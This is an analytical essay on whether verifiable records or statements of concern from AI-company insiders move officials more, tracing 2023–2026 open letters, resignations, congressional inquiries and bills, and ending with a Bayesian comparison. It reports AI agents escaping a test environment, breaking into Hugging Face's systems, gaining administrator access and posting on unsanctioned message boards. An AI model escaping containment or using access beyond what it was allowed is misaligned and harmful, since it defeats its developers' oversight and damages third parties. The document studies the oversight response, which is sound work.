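# Documentary evidence versus expressed concern in disclosures about AI risk

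## What insiders disclose and how officials can respond

People who work at AI companies sometimes warn governments or the public that the systems they help build could do serious harm. Some express their concern by estimating the chance of catastrophe, signing an open letter, or resigning and explaining why. Others disclose records that other people can check, such as test results, emails or logs. Officials have responded to both, but it is less clear whether records lead them to do more than statements do, and if so why. The evidence comes from economic theory, research on how officials use information, older regulated industries, and disclosures about AI up to December 2026.

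### What staff see that outsiders do not

Most of these warnings come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their staff work with models that the public will not get for months, if ever. They run evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, and see the results first. The companies publish only some of these results. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI chose to tell the public that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, a statement quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025).

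Staff also keep incident logs, which are time-stamped records of what an AI system did and how people responded. These logs matter most after a loss-of-control incident, in which a system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer fails to stop it in time. In the best-known case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

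Staff also hear the arguments about deadlines. Months before that break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time. The New York Times saw the messages, and Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries its account.

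Insiders describe a wide gap between what AI companies know and what outsiders know. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), an open letter from thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says that the companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI fired them from its safety staff in the autumn of 2026, says that people in their line of work "see risks before anyone else".

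People who want a hearing have a reason to make this claim, but the questions that members of Congress could not get answered suggest the same thing. In September 2026, Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, was still asking OpenAI how many times its models had reached the internet without permission, and what risk level the company had assigned, before testing began, to the models in the July incident. Someone inside the company could presumably have looked up the risk level quickly.

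### Two kinds of disclosure, and the mixtures

Expressed concern is a statement of belief or worry about AI risk without a record that others can check. Documentary evidence is a record made for a purpose other than disclosure, and others can check its origin and content.

Suppose an engineer fears that her company's next model will slip out of its test environment. She could resign and post that she sees a one-in-five chance of the company losing control of it, and that management will not listen. Or she could hand a Senate committee one page of a log showing that a test agent used a stolen password to reach the internet at 02:14, an alarm went off at 02:20, and a manager wrote "continue the run, release date stands" at 09:05. Both disclosures concern the same danger. The post covers more of it, including what may happen in the future, but gives the committee nothing to verify. The log covers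 only seven hours, but the committee can request the copy on the server and question the manager.

William Saunders, who signed the 2024 letter, made nearly the same distinction in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. Saunders defined a "risk-related concern" as an argument that a system is causing or could cause harm, and confidential information as anything non-public about the company, including internal discussions. Staff can usually publish such an argument but not a log. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe the legal protection for those who disclose confidential material anyway as patchy.

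Many disclosures fall between documentary evidence and expressed concern. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), resigned and argued in The Atlantic that the company's culture was broken. That argument is expressed concern, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) notes that he also pointed to the Hugging Face breach. Readers can look up the breach, but they cannot check the conclusion about OpenAI's culture that he drew from it.

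The emails about monitoring are a different hybrid. They are records, but the Times viewed them without publishing them, so everyone else, including Congress, has to rely on the reporters' account. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats cited the newspaper when they raised the warnings with OpenAI on 29 October.

An anonymous employee's description of a record or an event is even weaker evidence. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) relies on five unnamed people for the claim that staff had raised security concerns inside OpenAI since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Five sources who agree are stronger evidence than one, but an official cannot call any of them as a witness.

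A fair test for all these mixtures is whether an official who doubted the disclosure could ask for something specific. A committee could demand the emails by subject and approximate date, but it would have nothing specific to request in response to the claim that "the culture is broken."

### How a record reaches officials

A record can reach officials through a leak, the company's own publication, an outside investigator, or a subpoena (a legally enforceable demand for documents or testimony). Officials need to know whether the record is genuine and whether it is complete, and how sure they can be of each varies a good deal by route.

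Officials cannot tell at first whether leaked pages are genuine or give a fair picture. The leaker chose the pages, usually to support a case, and the company can call them forged or out of context. Leaks are useful, however, for exposing gaps in what officials already have. On 31 August, OpenAI answered a letter from Casar. The Times reported the emails a month later, and the House Democrats then pointed out that OpenAI's answer had not mentioned the warnings.

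Records that a company voluntarily publishes are very likely genuine, since it has little reason to forge evidence against itself, but they may be incomplete. Casar called OpenAI's answer insufficient because the company had not released the logs he asked for, and because a footnote acknowledged earlier incidents in May and June without describing or counting them. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) also found Anthropic's reply about its own security lapses inadequate. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details from its report on the break-in, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The European Commission's AI Office also judged both companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement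 test over lab incidents* (2026).

An outside investigator can do better on both points, as far as the company allows. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe working at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days after the Hugging Face incident. (Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models; Greenblatt worked for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.) They were able to state that OpenAI had made no redactions important to their conclusions other than those they noted. This is a real assurance about the published report, but it does not cover material they never saw. Casar objected that they could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May. Senator Richard Blumenthal's account of the period differs from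 Casar's. Relying on the Times, he described it as a single week in the letter his office published as *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*.

The Decoder reports that METR also wants to run the models itself, read complete transcripts and interview staff so that it can investigate thoroughly. Some investigators can find evidence without anyone's permission, including evidence that OpenAI did not select. Blumenthal's letter also cites researchers who found nearly 20,000 such posts left on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's.

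A subpoena gives the strongest assurance, because withholding or falsifying documents can bring a penalty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can issue a similar order called a civil investigative demand, and by statute the company must swear that it has handed over everything the demand covers. But a subpoena only covers what its drafter thought to ask for, and drafters often learn what to ask for from a leak or a published report.

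### The response scale

Official reactions range from a remark to an order, and a scale of six levels makes them comparable.

| Level | What the official does | Who can do it in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public comment | Speaks or posts about the danger | Any member of Congress, governor or agency head |
| 2. Inquiry | Asks a company for answers that it may lawfully refuse | A member of Congress by letter; a committee by opening an investigation |
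| 3. Legal compulsion | Demands documents or testimony under threat of penalty | A committee with subpoena power; a regulator such as the FTC; a state attorney general |
| 4. Enforcement against a named firm | Sues, fines or restricts one company | A regulator; a state attorney general; a federal department under existing powers |
| 5. General binding rule | Imposes duties on every developer of a given kind | Congress or a state legislature; a regulator, where a statute lets it write rules |
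| 6. Halt to training | Orders a developer to stop training a model | Congress by statute; a court by injunction; the president, if at all, through emergency powers meant for other things |

The steps on the scale are not equal in size, and a company may fear a well-aimed inquiry more than a clumsy lawsuit. Some events that look high on the scale belong lower down or off it. Blumenthal and Hawley's bill would require developers to submit information to the Department of Energy before deploying advanced systems, but it becomes a general binding rule only if it passes. Executive Order 14409 set up a review of frontier models before release, but the review is voluntary. By late October 2026, according to the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. No official had ordered the pause. The Democrats asked the company to keep it in place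 until independent oversight exists, and that request counts as an inquiry.

The European Union already has a general binding rule. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Act also obliges companies to report serious incidents without being asked, though Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* established that OpenAI had filed no report on one of its own. Since 2023, China has required a security assessment before companies offer many generative AI services to the public, but its regulators publish little about their dealings with companies, so outsiders can seldom tell what prompted an intervention.

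Almost any disclosure gets some reaction. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a post accusing the company of gambling with people's lives, members of both parties responded within days, which is evidence against the common view that statements achieve nothing. Disclosures are better compared by how high on the scale the response reaches, how soon it comes and how long it lasts. A fast or lasting response can still be low on the scale. OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and by the end of the month Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, had asked the company for a briefing. Casar kept up pressure for eighty days, from a first letter on 10 August to the one he led on 29 October, but it never rose above inquiry in that time.

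### Working out what moved an official

Officials rarely say what prompted them to act, and when they do, they may give several reasons. On 8 September 2026 Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation of OpenAI. In a letter quoted in International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026), he set out what the company had known and when: message boards by May, an exploit that gave agents administrator access on 26 June, and a rebuilt server and a restart in early July. He also wrote that three Anthropic researchers had that week put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.

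News outlets differed on why Hawley opened his investigation. Axios reported that he was responding to the findings of OpenAI's own investigation. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* says he acted in light of the researchers' warnings. CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* quotes "new, disturbing evidence" as his reason and presents the warnings as an additional one.

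The dates suggest that the researchers' warnings prompted Hawley to write on 8 September, since the researchers had spoken only that week and OpenAI had published its report nearly two weeks earlier, in late August. But every specific accusation he made against the company comes from the report. The warnings may have determined when he wrote, and the report what he could accuse OpenAI of. The timing may also mean very little, because 8 September was the day after Labor Day, when Washington goes back to work.

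Blumenthal (2026) sent a letter a day later. In his footnotes he cites the METR investigation, the Times, the researchers' page on the German website and three online posts, and he mentions neither Coxon's resignation nor the 10 per cent figure. He may still have been responding to more than records, because footnotes indicate what an official thinks will stand up in public, which may differ from his reason for writing. Citations therefore probably overstate the influence of documents somewhat, since a senator can defend a demand more easily if it rests on a dated log than if it rests on a researcher's fear.

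At higher levels of government, there may be no documents to read. In *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), Sen. Mark Warner's office announced a letter in which five Democratic senators complained that the administration's standards for judging a model's national security risk were opaque. When an administration acts on a model without giving its reasons, outsiders have little evidence beyond the order of events.

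## What probability estimates, open letters and resignations have achieved

Warnings from inside the AI industry have led to inquiries, and presidents and prime ministers did a fair amount in response in 2023, but little or no legislation has followed. Many people believe that these warnings have never moved officials. For example, The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) describes Geoffrey Hinton, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who all left senior research posts at Google or OpenAI, as insiders who had warned since 2023, and claims that Congress "ignored them all".

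### The open letters of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter. Its signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

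The letter did not achieve what it requested. No lab stopped, no government ordered one to, and Musk launched his own AI company in July. Some officials responded, though lower on the response scale. In April, a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act called for a summit of world leaders. They wrote that they shared some of the signatories' concerns but found parts of the letter alarmist.

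The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on 30 May that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no evidence or policy proposal. Its force came from its signatories, among them Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

People who credit these statements with real effects can point to the five months that followed. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said his government was looking at the extinction statement carefully, and a week later he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the statement aloud in her annual address to the European Parliament in September. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries and the European Union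 signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. Two days before the summit opened, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, using a Korean War-era law to require developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results to the government.

The order counts as a general binding rule, level 5 on the response scale, though it required little. Developers had to report, but they did not have to stop if the results were bad. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after it was issued.

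There is also a reasonable case against crediting the statements. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and ministers could try it. Sunak had met the heads of the same three companies on 24 May, six days before the extinction statement, and his office's account of that meeting already mentioned existential threats. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021. No government adopted the one concrete measure that the pause letter's signatories had asked for. The statements probably still had some effect. Officials were already looking for something to do about AI, and the statements made it respectable for a head of government to talk about extinction, which had sounded eccentric at the start of the year.

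Congress did less. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held closed "AI Insight Forums" with executives and researchers. More than 60 senators took part, according to The News International, and the result was a framework but no law. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), who had written to Schumer in June 2023 to object to off-the-record meetings, call the closed doors a consequential mistake in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. If they are right, the warnings got the Senate's attention, but the Senate wasted it by meeting in private.

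### Employees go public, 2024 to early 2026

Leike had co-led the OpenAI team that worked on controlling future systems smarter than people. On 17 May 2024, after resigning, he posted a thread saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Jacob Coxon's resignation in 2026 drew 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's thread, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. That would put Leike's thread at about six million views.

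In July five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked, among other things, whether the company would honour its promise to devote a fifth of its computing power to safety research. The letter was an inquiry (level 2), and Leike can take some credit for it, since the promise concerned his team. But the senators also asked about OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements, which reporters had already published. Even the question closest to Leike's complaint relied on the public record, because OpenAI had made the promise publicly in 2023.

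*A Right to Warn*, published that June with thirteen signatories, addressed companies rather than governments. It asked them not to enforce agreements that bar criticism, to set up an anonymous channel to boards and regulators, and not to punish staff who go public after other channels have failed. In May 2025, Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced a bipartisan bill to protect AI whistleblowers, but Congress has yet to pass it. California's frontier AI law of September 2025 does protect certain employees who report a catastrophic risk.

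It is hard to say how much the letter influenced that law, because California's legislature was already debating a frontier AI bill when the letter came out. The governor vetoed that bill in the autumn. Still, the thirteen signatories made the most modest request of anyone who issued a public warning before 2026, and they came closest to getting what they asked for.

The resignations of early 2026 led to much less. In February Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned and wrote in a public letter that the world was in peril. Two days later Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, announced her resignation in a New York Times essay. The press covered both widely, but neither is known to have prompted an inquiry or bill. Their subjects may partly explain why. Sharma wrote about several crises at once and made no specific charge against Anthropic that a committee could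 take up, while Hitzig's complaint was about advertising in ChatGPT, which has little to do with catastrophe.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

On Tuesday 8 September 2026 Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He attached no memo, test result or log. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure of the race, though he did not call it fake. In his account, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies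 should not be making such a decision alone.

The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The next day Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reported what leaving had cost Coxon. How much he gave up is uncertain. He had been at Anthropic for four months at most, and by some accounts he left two months before his shares vested, so he gave up money he expected but did not yet have, though this is still more than most people give up to publish an opinion.

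Colleagues still at Anthropic then backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at above 10 per cent. He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that extinction could come in the next few years. According to paddo, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

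Hubinger's number was a personal estimate, and outsiders could check neither it nor Coxon's posts. It mattered publicly because of his position. Critics can say that someone who quits has a grudge or a new career in mind, but Hubinger still worked for the company whose lack of a plan he was describing. The News International credited his confirmation with making the difference in Congress, since lawmakers would find it hard to dismiss as activism. That is plausible, though the same article gets another cause badly wrong, as the history of the Senate bill will show.

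### The reaction in Congress

Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) found that the reaction was broader than after earlier statements by OpenAI and Anthropic staff, and that it drew in lawmakers who do not often engage forcefully on AI. Democrats led it, joined by a smaller number of Republicans. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman from Florida, asked for a special session on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, wrote that Congress could not ignore the realities of AI, though he wanted AI to "flourish" and asked for prudent policymaking. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, talked about catastrophic risks on "The View", a daytime television programme.

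Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, counted dozens of members calling for urgent action within three days, but described federal lawmakers as at the "concepts of a plan" stage. The House had four working days left before a six-week recess that would last past the midterm elections, and its Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency. The bill Speaker Mike Johnson planned to bring to the floor dealt narrowly with data centres. Many Democrats were already talking about AI as an issue to take up in 2027, when they hoped to hold a majority.

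Almost everything that probability estimates, open letters and resignations have achieved is at level 1, public comment. The main exception is Josh Hawley's investigation of OpenAI, which relied on both the researchers' warnings and the company's own incident report.

The warning also failed to persuade some members. A Democrat who was the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of a committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who arrive with extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. This is one anonymous remark, so it is weak evidence. But the same lawmaker supported one of the main responses to the warning, a select committee on AI, because it would be "a waste" to have their own staff learn the subject when a panel could do the work. Counting supporters of a proposal will therefore overstate how many people the warning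 persuaded.

The leaders took a harder line within a week. Johnson said on 15 September that companies could police themselves and that a moratorium would cost the United States its lead over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, rejected the word "hoax" but also wanted regulation to start with the industry.

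### Attacks on Coxon's background

Coxon had offered his own judgement and no records, so critics attacked him personally. Two days after the posts, Bolt (2026) wrote in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, on the conservative site Townhall, that the story had become a lot more complicated.

The fullest version of the criticism came from Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argued that Coxon already feared AI when he went to work at the leading companies and then picked his moment to speak, whereas the public believed he was a programmer who had become afraid of what he was building. Goertzel pointed to Coxon's 2021 fellowship at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change how politics works. The college has reportedly taken money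 from funds linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and counts AI among the gravest risks. Goertzel also cited a claim that a foundation close to the movement gave Coxon a scholarship of $20,159 in 2022, but he called the exact figure "online gossip" because the records of recipients no longer seem to be public.

Goertzel conceded that Coxon's technical credentials were real and that his fear seemed heartfelt. If the biography is accurate, it weakens the inference that the work itself changed a neutral observer's mind. It has no bearing on whether the companies cut corners under pressure, and it does not explain Hubinger's reply or Amodei's. But listeners who cannot check a claim have to judge the person making it, so a 27-year-old's scholarship became part of an argument about federal law.

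### The bill that the resignation did not start

The News International wrote that the resignation "got three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate" to back the same legislation: Cruz, the Republican majority leader John Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The dates rule this out. By the end of July, Thune was telling Reuters that the bill had occupied him "for quite a while". Aides told Roll Call that it built on a similar bill that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. A bill begun on the 8th would have had to be written very quickly to be ready by then.

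Cruz, too, could have joined the talks without changing his views. He had spent the past year trying to stop states from regulating AI and had lost a vote on it 99 to 1. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, described the draft using information from a Senate aide and lobbyists. It would have given Cruz some of what he wanted by barring states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. The same part of the measure would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators were also discussing a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block the release of a model it considered unsafe.

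The resignation may have helped the bill, but any effect was brief. One day after reporting momentum, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the negotiators disagreed over how far to go. Trump suggested on 14 September that he would not sign new rules for AI. On 15 September, Thune questioned whether the bill would get "any traction", and his deputy, John Barrasso, saw nothing close to a vote. By the next morning, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance of acting before the midterms was essentially gone. At the end of the month, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), they doubted that senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. No such bill had become law by early December.

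Other proposals had a similar history. Solender (2026) wrote in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the warnings had "breathed new life into" existing bipartisan bills. Most of the ideas that members promoted that month already existed.

| Proposal | Under way before 8 September? | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Yes, in draft | Duty to take reasonable care; government auditors; possible blocks on release |
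| Hawley and Blumenthal | Yes | Energy Department programme to test advanced AI |
| Obernolte and Trahan | Yes | Public safety frameworks from large developers; three-year override of state AI laws |
| Lieu and Moran | Yes | "Kill switch" in powerful models; federal power to order shutdowns |
| Sanders and Casar | No bill yet | Ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI; new federal department |
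| Select or joint committee | Unclear; public from that week | A dedicated panel on AI |

### A bill to stop development, and a committee to study it

The clearest candidate for a new bill that followed the resignation, and the most drastic, is legislation to pause advanced AI. Senator Bernie Sanders said within days of Coxon's posts that he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce it, and they unveiled it on 23 September. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the terms. The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence, which it defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also halt development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then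 need federal approval before deployment. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

If Congress passed the bill, this would be level 6, a halt to training. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Its sponsors did not need a resignation to alarm them, since Casar had been pressing OpenAI about the July break-in since 10 August. But the public warnings did bring the bill supporters. Employees of AI companies endorsed it by name, among them Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Endorsements from people who build the technology made it harder to dismiss such a severe bill as ignorant of how AI works.

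The proposal for a select committee has lasted better than any of the bills, perhaps because it commits nobody to a view about extinction. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, proposed a bipartisan committee in the week of the resignation. Ted Lieu had privately suggested the same thing to House Democratic leaders, who had not decided. Some members disliked the idea because a new panel might encroach on existing committees. On 29 September, the day Semafor reported that the Senate talks had stalled, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a Senate panel to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

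The Democrats then won both houses in the midterms, and the idea became part of a contest between Schumer and Chris Van Hollen to lead the Senate majority. On 19 November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both men asking for a plan for AI regulation from the first day (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He proposed a select committee with real power and resources, and suggested that the Senate consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Van Hollen replied four days later, offering a joint committee of both parties, mandatory independent evaluation of the leading companies and liability for developers (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026). Senate Democrats were still debating how best to move quickly (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, 2026).

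None of these panels existed by early December. A select committee with subpoena power could let Congress compel evidence instead of only requesting it, but the new Congress would have to create the committee first. The bills will lapse if this Congress does not pass them before it ends in January 2027.

### What the resignation added to the break-ins

Coxon posted seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and by then Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models. Congress might have reacted to the incidents in September even if Coxon had stayed in his job.

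Several people who demanded action cited the incidents as a reason. When Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in mid-September for a vote on their bill, they wrote that agents hacking into public systems had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. Amodei called for the industry to slow down a few days after the resignation and cited the Hugging Face attack as one reason, according to *The people building the most powerful AI* (Carson, 2026). Carson's campaign group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), joined a coalition whose 16 September letter to the Senate says that the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" together demand a strong response (ARI, 2026).

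In the seven weeks before the posts, Congress knew about the incidents and, by the end of August, had a large amount of detail about them. The known responses in that period were specific questions to OpenAI from a few members, chiefly Casar and the two leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee. In the week after the posts, dozens of members spoke, but most made no specific request. By this comparison, the resignation drew responses from many more members but did not lead to stronger ones. The comparison is rough because Congress was on its summer recess for much of the seven weeks, and some members might have spoken up on their return anyway.

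A comparison with Leike suggests that the break-ins and Coxon's warning reinforced each other. Leike was more senior than Coxon and made a similar complaint about priorities, but in May 2024 no AI agent had broken into another company, and senators took two months to write a letter. In 2026 the break-ins made Coxon's warning easier to believe, because something like what he feared had just happened on a small scale. His warning also gave members who had not read a technical report on agents and message boards a short reason to care about one. But Coxon also had Hubinger's support, had visibly given up money and had a far larger audience than Leike, and a single case cannot show how much each of these contributed.

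The resignation also had effects outside Congress. Altman publicly agreed with Amodei's call to slow down, and both men said they would give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. AI-related shares fell around the world on 14 September. Trump posted his "hoax" message the same day, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He already opposed restrictions on AI, but the warnings may have made his position harder for him to abandon, and for Republicans in Congress to defy, by prompting him to state it so loudly.

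The president's opposition and the four days left on the House calendar before recess make September a poor test of whether expressed concern can produce binding rules. A leaked log would have faced the same obstacles. The late-August reports, which were full of checkable detail, had not got a bill through Congress either.

By November, the members shaping the next Congress's agenda had mostly stopped citing the resignation. Hickenlooper wrote that AI experts were warning of a catastrophic incident in the short term, but he named neither Coxon nor Hubinger and put entry-level jobs, energy bills and farmers' water ahead of that warning. Van Hollen cited cyber disruptions and AI hacking. Hickok and Rotenberg noted that more than half of midterm voters had called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but because the question combined the two, the result doesn't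 show how many of those voters feared extinction and how many were worried about their electricity bills.

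## Why a record that can be checked should change beliefs more than a statement

Politics explains much of why Congress did so little after the warnings of September 2026. But a resignation may also be weak evidence, and if it is, a careful official was right not to change their beliefs much because of it. Probability theory and economics offer ways to work out how much a disclosure should change someone's beliefs.

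### One official, two disclosures

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, built an influential theory of disclosure on this ratio. In his terms, news is neutral if it is equally probable whatever the truth, and it should not change anyone's beliefs.

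Suppose an official thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a developer's testing is dangerous. Her odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Then a researcher resigns and posts an alarmed account of the company. She thinks this had a probability of 0.6 if the testing is dangerous and 0.3 if it is not. The ratio is 2, so her odds double to 2 to 19, and her probability that the testing is dangerous rises to 2/21, or about 9.5 per cent.

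Now suppose she instead receives a log that her staff have authenticated. It shows a test agent loose on the internet while managers let the run continue. She puts the probability of seeing such a log at 0.5 if the testing is dangerous and 0.02 if it is not. The ratio is 25, so the odds become 25 to 19 and her belief that the testing is dangerous rises to about 57 per cent.

If the testing is dangerous, the log is a little less likely to reach her than the resignation. It is still stronger evidence, because she would rarely see such a log from a careful developer. The figures are invented, but real arguments about resignations are often about the 0.3, the chance of a resignation even if the testing is sound. AI companies employ many people who feared AI before they joined, and one of them might quit in alarm anyway. When Ben Goertzel objected that Coxon had been afraid all along, he was in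 effect claiming that the 0.3 should be higher.

A company can challenge the 0.02 in the same way. Suppose that at a careful developer one daily log in a thousand looks terrible out of context. A leaker who can choose from a hundred days of logs then has nearly a 10 per cent chance of finding one. If the official raises the 0.02 to 0.10 for this reason and leaves the 0.5 alone, the ratio falls from 25 to 5 and her belief reaches only 21 per cent, even though every page of the log may be genuine.

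| What the official learns | Probability if testing is dangerous | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An alarmed resignation | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 9.5% |
| An authenticated log | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 | 57% |
| A log that may be a misleading extract | 0.5 | 0.10 | 5 | 21% |
| The resignation and the doubtful log | 0.30 | 0.03 | 10 | 34% |

### Ten resignations from one circle

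Many statements together can be strong evidence if they are independent. If one resignation doubles the odds, ten independent resignations would double them ten times, giving a likelihood ratio of 1,024 and raising the official's belief above 98 per cent. Five would give a ratio of 32, which is higher than the ratio for the authenticated log.

Resignations are independent if, given the truth about the testing, one person's resignation does not make another's more likely. Resignations by colleagues who share a team, a group chat and a reading list are rarely independent. In the extreme case, nine people would follow the first in resigning whether or not the testing was dangerous. Their resignations would then provide no further evidence about the testing, and the official's estimate should stay at 9.5 per cent.

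Most real cases probably fall in between. If each of the nine is 10 per cent more likely to follow when the testing really is dangerous, the combined ratio is 2 × 1.1⁹, or about 4.7. The ten resignations would then raise her belief to 20 per cent, slightly less than one doubtful log would.

The weight of several statements depends on how many separate observations lie behind them. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who had been Coxon's colleagues, backed him in response to his post. Their support should count for something, since they had their own view of the research, but for less than two warnings from people who had never heard of him. Documents have the same weakness, since ten newspaper articles about one set of emails all rest on the same emails.

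### When belief is high enough to act

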